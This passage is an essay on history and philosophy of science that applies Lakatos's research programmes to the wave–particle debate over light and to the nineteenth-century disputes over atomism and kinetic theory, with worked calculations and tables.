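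Huygens had more trouble with shadows. His wavelets also spread behind an obstacle, and he said only that they are "too feeble to produce light there", without calculating how feeble. He left out colour. He thought the blows at the source came at irregular intervals, so his waves had no fixed length that could distinguish red from blue.

Huygens was also puzzled by what happens when light passes through two pieces of Iceland crystal. The first piece splits a ray in two. If the second piece is lined up with the first, it does not split either ray again, but if it is turned partway round, it splits each ray and there are four. Huygens concluded that the first crystal must give light "a certain form or disposition", but admitted he could not say what it was. Physicists now call this effect polarisation.

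### Why Newton's followers preferred particles

Isaac Newton's main objection to the wave theory was that if light were a wave, it would bend into shadows as sound does. People can hear a cannon behind a hill, but a star disappears when a planet passes in front of it. A stream of particles goes straight on unless a force acts on it. The English physician Thomas Young quoted this objection at length in *On the theory of light and colours*, a lecture of 1801.

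Particles also seemed to explain the behaviour of the two crystals better. In a sound wave, the air moves back and forth along the direction of travel, so the wave is the same on every side. If light were such a wave, turning the second crystal should make no difference. Newton suggested that rays of light have sides, which is easier to imagine for a particle.

The particle theory could explain refraction too. A dense body attracts the particles as they approach, which increases their speed towards the surface but leaves their speed along it unchanged. This gives the same law of sines but with the ratio of speeds inverted, so light should travel one and a half times as fast in glass as in air. Nobody could yet measure the speed of light over short distances, so both explanations survived.

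But the particle theory also needed extra assumptions. Newton had found that the colours of a thin film of air between two pieces of glass disappear and return as the gap widens. To explain this, he supposed that light passes through alternating "fits" of easy reflection and easy transmission, and suggested that vibrations in an ether cause them. Young collected several pages of Newton's remarks in favour of an ether.

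### Euler and his readers

On the usual account, the wave theory then received little attention for a century. The historian Casper Hakfoort (1995), in *Euler's ‘Nova theoria’ (1746)*, agrees that Huygens's book met with a limited response and that readers virtually ignored a later prize essay by Johann II Bernoulli. But in 1746 the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler published a new theory of light as vibrations in an ether that provoked more discussion than any earlier alternative to the particle theory. Hakfoort regards Euler's theory, not Huygens's, as the first serious rival to the particle theory. According to a summary of his book at the bookseller Powell's, Euler's theory was the most popular in Germany for thirty-five years, until new chemical experiments helped the particle theory suddenly overtake it around 1795.

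Euler added to the theory as well as popularising it. He treated colour as the frequency of a vibration, like the pitch of a note, which Huygens could not have done because his waves were irregular. *Leonhard Euler's Wave Theory of Light* (Pedersen 2008) describes how Euler's account became more mathematical over time. Euler successfully predicted the shapes of achromatic lenses, which combine materials to cancel the coloured edges that ordinary lenses produce. Newton had thought such lenses impossible. But Euler based his calculation on an incorrect law of dispersion, the rule for how much each colour bends, and Pedersen considers most of Euler's mathematical arguments guesswork.

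In Lakatos's terms, this is a mixed record. The lenses confirmed a prediction, but the law behind it was a guess that had little to do with waves. Lakatos would probably have called that success ad hoc₃, because it did not follow from the programme's plan. Euler's explanation of colour did follow from it, but nobody found a convincing answer to Newton's objection about shadows, or any explanation of the two crystals.

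The wave theory before 1800 was therefore neither flourishing nor clearly degenerating. It was mostly dormant in Britain and France, but its supporters had not retreated through a series of failed versions, as Prout's had. Dormancy and degeneration can occur separately. Prout's hypothesis attracted many able chemists in the decades when none of its new predictions came true, whereas the wave theory had almost no supporters in London in 1800, although its theories were no worse than in 1690. A historian can detect dormancy by counting a programme's adherents, but has to examine its predictions to detect degeneration.

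### Young's principle and a pair of dark lines

Young studied sound before he turned to light. Two notes of nearly equal pitch produce a beat by alternately strengthening and cancelling each other, and in 1801 he proposed that light waves combine in the same way, an effect he called interference. Two waves of equal length reinforce each other if they arrive in step, but cancel if one arrives half a wavelength late, because its forward motion then coincides with the other's backward motion.

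Thomas Young saw at once that interference explained the colours of Newton's thin films. Light reflected from the back of the film travels further than light reflected from the front, so a given colour disappears and returns as the film thickens. Young also tested the principle on a piece of glass ruled with fine parallel lines. As he tilted the glass, the brightest red appeared at four angles between 10 and 45 degrees. Their sines were in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, as expected if the extra path grew by one wavelength each time.

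Young described a simpler test in a further lecture in 1803, *Experiments and Calculations relative to physical Optics*. He let sunlight through a pinhole and held a strip of card a thirtieth of an inch wide in the beam. Coloured fringes appeared inside the card's shadow, and the middle was always white. When he blocked the light passing one edge of the card, all the inner fringes vanished, although light still came round the other edge. The fringes therefore required light from both sides.

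He also calculated wavelengths from the fringes outside a shadow. In one experiment he put a wire 0.083 inches thick at 32 inches from the pinhole and watched its shadow on a wall 250 inches from the pinhole. The first dark lines on either side of the shadow were 1.165 inches apart, so each was 0.5825 inches from the centre.

Young assumed that a dark line appears where light coming straight from the pinhole meets light reflected from the edge of the wire. To compare the two paths, note that a path of length L that ends a small distance s to one side is longer than L by about s²/2L. The direct path is

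250 + 0.5825² / 500 = 250.0006786 inches

The other path runs 32 inches to the edge of the wire, which is 0.0415 inches from the centre, and then 218 inches to the wall, moving a further 0.541 inches sideways:

32 + 0.0415² / 64 + 218 + 0.541² / 436 = 250.0006982 inches

The difference is 0.0000196 inches. If the first dark line marks a difference of half a wavelength, the wavelength is 0.0000392 inches.

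The second and third dark lines correspond to path differences of one and a half and two and a half wavelengths, so both should give the same wavelength. They give 0.0000276 and 0.0000258 inches. Young noticed the disagreement and attributed it to some unknown deviation of the light near the wire. The three experiments that seemed least affected gave an average wavelength of 0.0000254 inches, while Newton's thin films gave 0.0000224. Young thought these values were close enough to show that both effects have the same cause.

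### The reception of Young's theory

Henry Brougham, a lawyer with an amateur interest in optics, attacked Young in the *Edinburgh Review*, calling one of his papers "destitute of every species of merit". The philosopher Peter Achinstein recounts in *Waves and Scientific Method* (1993) that Brougham criticised Young for inventing hypotheses to explain optical effects instead of drawing conclusions from observations. William Whewell wrote in *Epoch of Young and Fresnel*, part of his nineteenth-century history of science, that the wave theory made few converts for a long time.

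Several explanations are personal. Nahum (2023), in *Objectivity and Honesty in Science*, suggests that Brougham wanted revenge because Young had mocked a mathematical paper, evidently Brougham's, in 1800. She also reports that Young was blunt. In France, Young had to contend with Pierre-Simon Laplace, the country's most powerful physicist, who wrote to him in 1817 that the passage of waves through different substances was far beyond the reach of calculation. In a history of the interference principle, as described by the bookseller Ex Libris, Nahum Kipnis wrote that the reasons for rejecting Young's theory were still unclear.

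John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who worked in Lakatos's tradition, thinks these explanations answer the wrong question (*Thomas Young and the ‘refutation’ of Newtonian optics*, 1976). They rest on the assumption that Young had already shown the wave theory to be better, so that only prejudice or bad luck could explain his failure to convince people. Worrall denies that Young had shown this.

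Young's papers support Worrall. He guessed wrongly that light casts sharp shadows because waves bend less in a very elastic medium. In 1801 he supposed that a denser layer of ether surrounds every solid body, but two years later he gave this up and supposed that ether passes through bodies as freely as the wind through a grove of trees. His calculation for the wire gave three different wavelengths, and he had nothing to say about the two crystals. He had also written that his theory did not strictly need any new experiments, because it could explain so many old ones.

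That last remark should not count too heavily against Young, because old facts can count as novel by Zahar's definition. Young said that the colours of thin films had convinced him and that the ruled glass then confirmed his view, so the ruled glass was a real success. His programme was progressing, but it had not yet overtaken its rival.

The particle programme was also still producing discoveries. In about 1808 Étienne-Louis Malus, a French army engineer who believed that light consists of particles, found that light reflected from a window at a certain angle behaves like light that has passed through Iceland crystal. He proposed that the particles have poles, like tiny magnets, and that reflection aligns them. His discovery made polarisation a much more important subject, and this was where Young's theory was weakest.

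### Fresnel's diffraction theory

Augustin Fresnel, a French road engineer, began working on light around 1814 and independently discovered interference. François Arago, a physicist at the Academy of Sciences in Paris, told him of Young's earlier work and became his main ally.

Fresnel's important step was to combine interference with Huygens's wavelets. He gave the wavelets a regular length and treated every point on the unblocked part of a wave as a source. To find the brightness at a point on the wall, he added up all the wavelets that reach it, allowing for how far out of step each one is. Young had considered only two rays, one of them from the edge, whereas in Fresnel's theory the edge only blocks part of the wave.

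For a long straight edge, the brightness compared with unobstructed light is

I = ½ [(½ + C)² + (½ + S)²]

where C and S are the integrals of cos(πt²/2) and sin(πt²/2) from 0 to v, and v measures the distance from the edge of the geometrical shadow. At that edge, v, C and S are all zero, so the brightness is a quarter of its normal value. It fades smoothly inside the shadow and rises and falls outside it. The first three dark lines come where the direct path and the path by way of the edge differ by 0.88, 1.88 and 2.88 wavelengths, not 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 as Young had assumed.

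Fresnel compared his theory with his own measurements of fringes, but Young's figures for the wire also show how much better Fresnel's theory was. In the table, each side of the wire is treated as a straight edge.

| Dark line | Difference between paths (inches) | Wavelength by Young's rule | Wavelength by Fresnel's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0000196 | 0.0000392 | 0.0000223 |
| Second | 0.0000413 | 0.0000276 | 0.0000220 |
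| Third | 0.0000645 | 0.0000258 | 0.0000224 |

With Fresnel's theory, the three values agree to within 2 per cent and match the 0.0000224 inches that Young had calculated from Newton's thin films. Their earlier disagreement came from Young's wrong assumption about the edge, not from poor measurements or an unknown deviation near the wire.

The theory also answered Newton's objection that light would bend into shadows if it were a wave. Light does bend into shadows, but how far it bends depends on its wavelength. A sound wave a foot long is about half a million times longer than a light wave, so sound spreads behind a hill, while the fringes of light round a wire are hard to see.

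### The bright spot

Fresnel submitted the theory for an Academy prize for work on diffraction. One of the judges, the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, worked out that if the theory was correct, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. *The physical interpretation of the wave theory of light* (James 1984) cites Arago's report of 1819 for both the prediction and the test.

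Leconte (2017), in *Predictive success, partial truth and duhemian realism*, points out that Fresnel had his own derivation, which is simpler than Poisson's and needs no integrals. It divides the wave around the disc into rings, each half a wavelength further from the centre of the shadow than the one inside it. Light from neighbouring rings arrives exactly out of step, so half the light from each ring cancels half the light from the ring inside it, and the other half cancels half the light from the ring outside it. The outermost rings contribute almost nothing because their light arrives at such a steep slant. This leaves half the contribution of the innermost ring, the one touching the disc. Without the disc, the same argument leaves half the contribution of the central zone, which is about as large. The centre of the shadow should therefore be as bright as if the disc were not there.

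Both definitions of a novel fact apply here. The particle theory gave no reason to expect a spot, and Fresnel had not used it to build his theory. (The astronomer Giacomo Maraldi had reported a spot like this in 1723, but people had forgotten it.)

The spot may have changed few minds, however. Leconte notes Worrall's suggestion that it carried little weight as evidence at the time, and *State of the field*, a review of philosophical work on prediction, lists Ronald Giere (1983) and Worrall (1989) as its main references on the dispute. The judges gave Fresnel the prize, but Poisson did not accept that light was a wave. Someone could accept that the mathematics predicted where light would fall and still hope to derive the same results from forces acting on particles.

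### Waves that move sideways

Polarisation was still the wave theory's worst problem. In 1819 Fresnel and Arago reported that two rays polarised at right angles do not interfere, in conditions where ordinary rays would cancel. If the ether moved back and forth along the ray, as air does in a sound wave, two rays travelling together could always cancel. The result makes sense if the ether moves across the ray, like a rope shaken at one end. One ray can then vibrate up and down and the other from side to side, so neither can cancel the other.

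Such waves are called transverse, and they also explain Huygens's two crystals. The first crystal separates the light into two rays that vibrate at right angles to each other. If the second crystal is lined up with the first or turned at a right angle to it, each ray already vibrates in one of the two directions that the second crystal separates, so it does not split again. At any other angle, each ray's vibration has a part in both directions, so the ray splits.

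According to James, Fresnel had privately considered transverse waves as early as 1816. Young also suggested a sideways motion in 1817, but thought it so small as to be physically negligible. Both had reason to hesitate, because a fluid cannot carry transverse waves through its interior. To carry them, the ether would have to resist changes of shape as a solid does, yet let the planets pass through it freely.

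Fresnel had adopted transverse waves to deal with a known anomaly, so at first they might have looked like an ad hoc adjustment, but they soon led to new predictions. In 1832 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton calculated from Fresnel's equations that a ray entering certain crystals in one particular direction should spread out into a hollow cone. Nobody had seen or expected this. Humphrey Lloyd, a physicist in Dublin, looked for the cone and found it.

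### Why the particle theory lost

Worrall dates the conversion of most scientists to the late 1820s and early 1830s, well after Young's lectures and the bright spot. A follower of Lakatos can explain the date by comparing what the two programmes had done by then. Supporters of the particle theory had explained thin films by giving the particles fits, polarisation by giving them poles, and diffraction by supposing that forces act on them near the edges of bodies. When Arago found that thin crystal plates produce colours in polarised light, the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot supposed that the particles' poles swing to and fro inside the crystal. Each new effect required a new property, and the properties seldom led to the next discovery. Fresnel explained all these effects with one kind of wave, and his equations later predicted the cone.

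On this account, the particle theory lost because its changes had become ad hoc while the wave theory was leading to new discoveries, not because Young or anyone else had refuted it. Its decline was also recent, since it had a good record up to about 1810, when Malus was still making discoveries with it.

*Reconstruction of the Optical Revolution* (Chen 1988) describes the historian Eugene Frankel's argument that the wave theory could not have won without social and political factors. In France these included the declining influence of Laplace and his circle after 1815. Such factors did affect how fast the theory spread. *Reception of the Undulatory Theory*, another chapter of Whewell's history, credits Arago with publicising the theory through a journal he helped to edit. The Paris Academy took years to print Fresnel's memoirs, and as late as December 1826 the St Petersburg Academy offered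 a prize for answering the objections to waves, apparently unaware that Fresnel had already answered several of them.

But the judges who gave Fresnel the prize included Laplace, Biot and Poisson, and Nahum reports that the decision was unanimous. Fresnel would have lost if loyalty to Laplace had settled such questions.

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought Frankel had turned to a political explanation too soon. Laudan judged theories by how many problems they solve, whether or not they predict anything new. He also argued that ideas about scientific method had changed. Brougham's generation distrusted any theory about unobservable things such as an ether, but by the 1830s more scientists would accept one if its predictions came true. Achinstein disagrees that the wave theorists relied on this method. In his view, they argued by elimination. Light must consist of either particles or waves,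 and the particle theory needed forces for which there was no independent evidence, so the wave theory was more probable even before anyone counted its successes.

These accounts differ on what persuaded people, but in all of them the wave theory explained more by 1830 than it had in 1803. The timing is the strongest evidence for Lakatos's version, since most conversions followed Fresnel's work on polarisation. The evidence that novel predictions in particular persuaded people is weaker. Hamilton's prediction of conical refraction came after most of the conversions, and Fresnel's explanations of long-known effects may have impressed people at least as much as the bright spot did.

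### Foucault's measurement

Huygens's wave theory implied that light travels more slowly in water than in air, and Newton's particle theory implied that it travels faster. Since water's refractive index is about 4/3, light's speed in water should be three-quarters of its speed in air according to the wave theory, and four-thirds according to the particle theory.

In 1850 the French physicist Léon Foucault compared the speeds of light in air and water with a spinning mirror. Light bounced off the spinning mirror to a fixed mirror and back. By the time the light returned, the spinning mirror had turned slightly and sent it in a new direction. The longer the light took, the further its image moved. When Foucault put a tube of water in the path, the image moved further, so light was slower in water.

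Foucault's experiment came some twenty years after the change from the particle theory to the wave theory, so it cannot have caused that change, although Chen notes that people long regarded it as the crucial experiment that decided between the two. It also did not make the particle theory logically impossible. In 1954 the historian A. I. Sabra was still discussing a suggested modification that would reconcile Newton's theory with the result. Foucault confirmed a 160-year-old prediction, much as Bessel's parallax confirmed what Copernicus had said about the stars.

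### What the neglected years contributed

The wave theory revived from dormancy rather than degeneration, and its earlier supporters' theories were still usable. Fresnel needed Huygens's wavelets, which had been in print since 1690, but he did not need anyone to have defended them in the meantime. Euler's many German readers did most to keep the idea of waves alive, yet they seem to have contributed little to its revival. Young dismissed Euler's system as either borrowed or not worth notice, and Fresnel knew little about earlier optics when he began.

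Opponents of the wave theory contributed more to its success, as Tycho had to Kepler's. Young calculated his first wavelengths from Newton's measurements of thin films, and Malus's discovery of polarization by reflection raised the problem that led Fresnel to transverse waves.

Patience mattered most within Fresnel's short career. He worked on transverse waves for about five years before publishing them, even though they required an ether that seemed physically absurd. By then the programme had already succeeded with the diffraction theory and the bright spot, so he was persisting with a progressive programme despite a serious anomaly.

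### Did the particle theory come back?

In 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets, or quanta. If the particle theory was degenerating in the 1820s, Einstein's proposal looks like a recovery of that theory after eighty years.

Einstein's proposal certainly led to confirmed predictions. When light falls on a metal it can knock out electrons, and Einstein gave the greatest energy that an electron can have afterwards as

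E = hν − W

where ν is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal. Brighter light should therefore release more electrons but not faster ones, and light below a certain frequency should release none, however bright it is. The American physicist Robert Millikan spent about ten years testing the formula. In 1916 he reported that it was correct, although he still rejected Einstein's explanation. In 1923 Arthur Compton showed that X-rays bounce off electrons as if they were particles with a definite momentum.

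The criteria that counted against Prout's programme also count against the corpuscular programme. Newton's followers thought light consisted of tiny bodies that obey the laws of mechanics and speed up when a dense substance attracts them. Einstein's quanta do not speed up in water, and their energy depends on frequency, which physicists had learned to measure by interference. Einstein also wrote in 1905 that the wave theory had proved excellent for purely optical effects and would probably never be replaced, and in 1909 he predicted a theory that would combine waves and particles.

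The two programmes also had different plans. Biot and Malus wanted to find the forces that act on particles of light. Einstein started from the heat radiation inside a closed oven, and noticed that at high frequencies the radiation's entropy varies with volume as a gas's does. He relied on recent measurements and the work of Max Planck and Wilhelm Wien, not on the surviving opponents of the wave theory. One of the last opponents was the Scottish physicist David Brewster, who objected in 1833 that waves could not explain why some substances absorb very particular colours. Physicists eventually explained this real anomaly with quanta, but Brewster's objection did not lead them to that explanation.

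The particle programme recovered only if its hard core is defined as the bare claim that light comes in separate units. That definition keeps only the part that survived, as a similar definition would for Prout's hypothesis. On any fuller definition, Einstein started a new programme, and someone who had defended Newton's particles until 1905 would have had to give up nearly everything they believed about them.

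## Atomism and what it means to fall behind a rival

In 1895 several leading scientists thought that the concept of atoms was no longer useful. Fifteen years later nearly all of them accepted that atoms exist. Lakatos used part of this history, the kinetic theory of heat, to argue for sheltering young programmes, but it may also show a programme degenerating and then recovering.

The word "atomism" covers at least two programmes. Chemists used atoms to explain the proportions in which substances combine, and their programme was in trouble in the 1830s. Physicists used moving molecules to explain heat and the pressure of gases, and their programme was in trouble in the 1890s. The ancient Greek theory of atoms is separate from both. As *Atomism Vindicated?* concludes, scientists learned about atoms from experiments and owed little to that philosophical tradition.

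### HO or H₂O

Chemists could not tell from weights alone whether water was HO, with an atomic weight of 8 for oxygen, or H₂O, with an atomic weight of 16. Dalton chose HO because he thought atoms of the same element repel each other, so the most stable compound would contain as few of them as possible. Chalmers, in *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science*, points out that this rule could not settle the formulas of even the two common oxides of carbon, since either could be the compound with one atom of each element.

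In 1809 the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that gases combine in simple proportions by volume. For example, two litres of hydrogen and one litre of oxygen make two litres of steam. This suggests that a litre of any gas contains the same number of particles. But then the particles in one litre of oxygen have to supply two litres of steam, so each particle of steam must contain half a particle of oxygen. Dalton thought this was absurd because he believed that atoms could not split.

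The Italian physicist Amedeo Avogadro proposed a way out in 1811. He suggested that the particles of oxygen gas are not single atoms but groups of atoms, now called molecules. If oxygen and hydrogen molecules each contain two atoms, the reaction is

2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O

and no atom has to split.

*On the Birth of Modern Chemistry* (Salvi, 2026) lists reasons why Avogadro's hypothesis made little impression. Chemists knew few gases, Avogadro worked in isolation, and his molecules looked like an invention to save the hypothesis. They also conflicted with Berzelius's theory that opposite electric charges hold compounds together, which could not explain why two identical atoms would attract each other. Berzelius accepted equal numbers of particles in equal volumes only for gaseous elements, and assumed that these particles were single atoms.

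### Dumas's vapour densities

In 1826 Jean-Baptiste Dumas, who later tried to rescue Prout's whole-number claim, invented a way to weigh the vapours of substances that are normally liquid or solid. If equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of atoms, comparing the weight of an element's vapour with that of an equal volume of hydrogen gives the element's atomic weight directly.

Dumas found the vapour density he expected for iodine, but not for mercury. Mercury vapour was about 101 times as dense as hydrogen, and that figure was a quarter of the atomic weight Berzelius then gave mercury. Dumas's 1832 thesis, *Dissertation sur la densité de la vapeur de quelques corps simples*, reported two more surprises. Phosphorus resembles nitrogen, which suggested that its vapour would be 2.16 times as dense as air, but he measured 4.35. Sulphur resembles oxygen, which suggested about 2.2, but he measured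 6.617, almost exactly three times as much. He had found the sulphur result years earlier but had not dared to publish it.

Dumas could not simply triple sulphur's atomic weight, because the old value fitted a rule discovered by Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit. They had found that an element's atomic weight multiplied by its specific heat, the heat needed to warm one gram by one degree, is about the same for most solid elements. Dumas wondered whether sulphur atoms might join into groups after the sulphur melts, and planned to test the vapour at lower temperatures. Sulphur atoms do form groups, but the groups break up at higher temperatures rather than lower ones. At about 1,000°C the vapour's density falls to the 2.2 he had expected.

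In 1833 Marc Antoine Gaudin solved the problem by letting the molecules of different elements contain different numbers of atoms. If a hydrogen atom weighs 1, a hydrogen molecule weighs 2, so the molecular weight of any other element is twice the density of its vapour relative to hydrogen. Dividing that molecular weight by the element's atomic weight gives the number of atoms in the molecule.

| Vapour | Density compared with hydrogen | Weight of a molecule | Weight of an atom | Atoms in a molecule |
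|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 101 | 202 | 200 | 1 |
| Phosphorus | 63 | 126 | 31 | 4 |
| Sulphur | 96 | 192 | 32 | 6 |

Few chemists took this up. They had no separate way to count the atoms in a molecule, so Gaudin could seem to be choosing whatever number made each density fit. According to *Jean-Baptiste Dumas dans les débats théoriques des années 1830-1860* (Gérard, 2002), the anomalies turned Dumas into a fierce opponent of atomism. Many chemists went back to plain combining weights and wrote water as HO.

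### How Cannizzaro restored the atom

Meanwhile, organic chemists worked out formulas by other means. The simplest formula that fits the composition of acetic acid is CH₂O. But chlorine can replace the acid's hydrogen in three steps, producing three similar acids, and a fourth portion of the hydrogen behaves differently. The molecule must therefore contain four hydrogen atoms, so its formula is C₂H₄O₂. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, this kind of reasoning had produced a nearly unique set of formulas by about 1860. Many chemists who used it spoke of portions or volumes and avoided committing themselves to atoms.

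In 1858 Stanislao Cannizzaro, a chemist in Genoa, published a general method based on Avogadro's hypothesis. He calculated the weight of a molecule from the density of its gas, and used chemical analysis to find each element's share of that weight. An atom cannot be split between molecules, so every molecule must contain a whole number of atoms of each element. The following figures determine the formula of water.

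| Gas | Density compared with hydrogen | Weight of a molecule | Hydrogen in it | Oxygen in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Hydrogen chloride | 18.25 | 36.5 | 1 | – |
| Steam | 9 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| Carbon monoxide | 14 | 28 | – | 16 |
| Carbon dioxide | 22 | 44 | – | 32 |
| Oxygen | 16 | 32 | – | 32 |

The smallest amount of hydrogen in any molecule is 1, and the smallest amount of oxygen is 16. All the other amounts are whole-number multiples of these. Steam contains 2 of hydrogen and 16 of oxygen, so it is H₂O. Oxygen gas contains 32 of oxygen, so it is O₂. The method gives only an upper limit on an atomic weight, since someone might discover a gas whose molecules contain 8 of oxygen. The more gases chemists tested without finding one, the more confident they could be in 16. Cannizzaro also checked his results against Dulong and Petit's rule, which supported an atomic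 weight of 200 for mercury.

Chemists failed to agree on atomic weights at an international congress in Karlsruhe in 1860. *Cannizzaro, Stanislao* reports that Cannizzaro's friend Angelo Pavesi handed out copies of Cannizzaro's 1858 pamphlet there, and that it persuaded many of the chemists after they had gone home.

Berzelius narrowed Avogadro's hypothesis to elements, and the narrower version failed when Dumas tested it. Gaudin's repair explained the results but led to no further discovery at the time, and the hypothesis then lay mostly dormant. It revived because organic chemists had produced formulas that agreed with it, and because Cannizzaro had many more gases to compare than Avogadro had. Cannizzaro credited Avogadro, Ampère and Dumas, and he relied on their publications and on Dumas's method of weighing vapours. His work did not depend on anyone having defended the hypothesis through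 the 1840s.

### The early success of kinetic theory

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained the pressure of a gas as the impact of flying particles. Suppose that a cubic box of side L contains N particles, each of mass m. A particle that moves straight towards one wall at speed u hits it every 2L/u seconds, and its momentum changes by 2mu each time, so it exerts an average force of mu²/L. Particles move in three dimensions, so u² is on average a third of the square of their full speed v. Adding up the particles and dividing by the area of the wall gives

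PV = Nmv² / 3

where P is the pressure and V the volume. If temperature depends only on the particles' average energy of motion, ½mv², then PV stays constant at a fixed temperature, which is Boyle's law. Avogadro's hypothesis follows too, because two gases with the same pressure, volume and temperature must have the same N.

Physicists took little notice of the idea until Rudolf Clausius developed it in 1857. He calculated that oxygen molecules at 0°C move at 461 metres a second. The Dutch meteorologist C. H. D. Buys-Ballot objected that a smell should then cross a room almost at once, when it takes a minute or so. Clausius replied that molecules keep colliding, so they travel only a short distance, the mean free path, before changing direction. Brush (2004), in *History of the Kinetic Theory of Gases*, remarks that this reply may have looked ad hoc, because Clausius had no independent way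 to estimate the path's length.

James Clerk Maxwell soon used it to make a surprising prediction about viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. When one layer of gas slides past another, molecules wander between the layers and carry momentum with them, which slows the faster layer. The viscosity is roughly

density × average speed × mean free path / 3

Maxwell derived from the kinetic theory that a gas's viscosity does not depend on its density. Halving the density leaves half as many molecules to carry momentum, but each travels twice as far before it collides, so the two effects cancel. A thin gas should therefore resist a swinging pendulum as much as a dense one does. The only measurements available seemed to show otherwise, and Maxwell expected his result to refute the theory. He then did the experiment himself and found that the viscosity of air stays the same over a wide range of densities.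 This was a novel fact by any definition, and it made a success of Clausius's assumption about molecular collisions, which had looked like an excuse.

Other predictions matched experiment only with added assumptions. In Maxwell's simplest model, viscosity grows with the square root of the absolute temperature, but he measured it growing in proportion to the temperature. He matched this result by assuming that molecules repel each other with a force that falls as the fifth power of their distance. Chalmers (2009), in *Thermodynamics and the Kinetic Theory*, classes this as accommodation because Maxwell chose the force to fit the measurements.

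### Specific heats

The theory's worst problem concerned how much heat a gas absorbs. According to Maxwell's equipartition theorem, molecules share energy equally among all the independent ways they can move, called degrees of freedom. If a molecule has f of them, the energy of a standard quantity of gas at absolute temperature T is fRT/2, where R is the gas constant. Warming the gas by one degree in a closed container therefore takes fR/2 units of heat. If the gas can expand, it takes another R, because the gas does work as it pushes outwards. The ratio of the two specific heats is

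(fR/2 + R) / (fR/2) = 1 + 2/f

A molecule can move in three directions and, unless it is perfectly round, spin about three axes. This gives it six degrees of freedom (f = 6), which implies a ratio of specific heats of 1.33. The measured ratio for oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen is about 1.4, and the gap was much too large to blame on measurement error.

Ludwig Boltzmann in Austria and Robert Bosanquet in England suggested a solution in 1877. If a molecule of two atoms is like two smooth balls joined together, collisions cannot make it spin about the line through both. That leaves five degrees of freedom, which gives a ratio of specific heats of 1 + 2/5, or exactly 1.4. Measurements on mercury supported this explanation. By Cannizzaro's method, mercury's molecules are single atoms, which, if smooth, have only three degrees of freedom, so the ratio should be 1.67. August Kundt and Emil Warburg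 had measured that value in 1876.

Maxwell was not satisfied with Boltzmann's answer. Hot gases give out light of particular colours, which suggested that their molecules vibrate internally, and each vibration adds two degrees of freedom. One vibration lowers the ratio of specific heats from 1.40 to 1.29, and many would bring it close to 1. Boltzmann's answer worked only if the vibrations took no share of the energy, and he had no good reason for assuming this. Maxwell thought the problem might drive physicists into a state of "thoroughly conscious ignorance", which he considered the start of every real advance.

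In *A case of irrationality?*, Barberousse asks how Maxwell and Boltzmann could reasonably keep developing a theory that the specific heats had refuted. Lakatos would answer that an anomaly alone is no reason to stop, and in the 1860s and 1870s the theory was still producing discoveries.

### Irreversibility

Newton's laws work equally well backwards. They would allow a smell to return to its bottle if every molecule in the room reversed its direction, but nobody has ever seen this happen. The second law of thermodynamics rules it out. One way to state this law is that a quantity called entropy never decreases in a system cut off from its surroundings.

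Maxwell and Boltzmann replied that such reversals are possible but extremely unlikely. The chance that ten molecules are all in the left half of a box is 1 in 1,024. For a hundred molecules it is about 1 in 10³⁰, and a thimbleful of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules. Chalmers argues that this reply was not ad hoc, because random motion had been part of Maxwell's theory from the start. But the reply turned the second law, which had never failed a test, into a statement about probabilities. This meant that tiny exceptions ought to occur, and no one had evidence of them.

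### Thermodynamics without atoms

Thermodynamics deals with heat, work and entropy, and needs no assumption about what matter is made of. From the 1870s, scientists applied it to chemistry and got results that atomists had not managed to get.

Many chemists had thought that only reactions that give out heat happen by themselves. Josiah Willard Gibbs, an American physicist, showed that at constant temperature and pressure the direction depends on

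ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

where ΔH is the heat that the reaction absorbs and ΔS is the gain in entropy. The reaction goes ahead if ΔG is negative.

Nitrogen peroxide, whose changing vapour density had been another anomaly for atomists, is a good example. The gas is a mixture of N₂O₄ and NO₂. Splitting 92 grams of N₂O₄ into NO₂ absorbs about 57,200 joules and raises the entropy by about 176 joules per degree. With each gas at atmospheric pressure, the change in free energy, ΔG, is 57,200 − 298 × 176, or about +4,800 joules, at 25°C. At 100°C it is about −8,400 joules. N₂O₄ therefore mostly stays intact when cold and splits when hot, although splitting absorbs heat. The calculation doesn't require atoms, because a chemist can read the formulas as shorthand for measured weights and volumes. Henri Deville, whose experiments agreed with Gibbs's theory of these vapours, opposed atomism.

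Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist and a founder of physical chemistry, became a leader of the energetics movement, which aimed to base science on energy and drop atoms altogether.

### Clark's case that kinetic theory degenerated

In *Atomism versus thermodynamics* (1976), Peter Clark, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applied Lakatos's standards to this rivalry. He calls kinetic theory one of the greatest achievements of nineteenth-century physics, but notes that leading scientists attacked it severely in the 1890s. Max Planck wrote that it faced "insurmountable obstacles" and had led to no new physical results. Ostwald thought it did "great harm to science".

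On Clark's account, which Chalmers reports in detail, the critics of kinetic theory had good scientific reasons. The theory had stopped guiding physicists to new experimental laws. Its equations for real gases were so difficult that physicists had to use approximations, which gave conflicting results for diffusion and heat conduction. Nobody could test which approximation was best. Boltzmann derived the behaviour of gases like nitrogen peroxide only in 1896, some twenty years after Gibbs, and he did so by adapting his assumptions to the known results. This is what Lakatos meant by a programme that explains facts only after a rival has found them.

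Clark thought the positive heuristic of thermodynamics was weak, because its two laws predict almost nothing until someone adds measured facts. To calculate how pressure changes the freezing point of water, for example, a physicist has to know that ice is less dense than water. Thermodynamics was nevertheless leading to new results while kinetic theory was not.

John Nyhof disagreed, and in his abstract on PhilArchive he attributes the reaction against kinetic theory mainly to philosophical objections, not scientific difficulties. Ernst Mach, for instance, thought science should describe connections between appearances and not guess at what lies behind them. Nyhof also thought the specific heats were a smaller problem than critics suggested, since Boltzmann's model of smooth molecules gave the right ratios.

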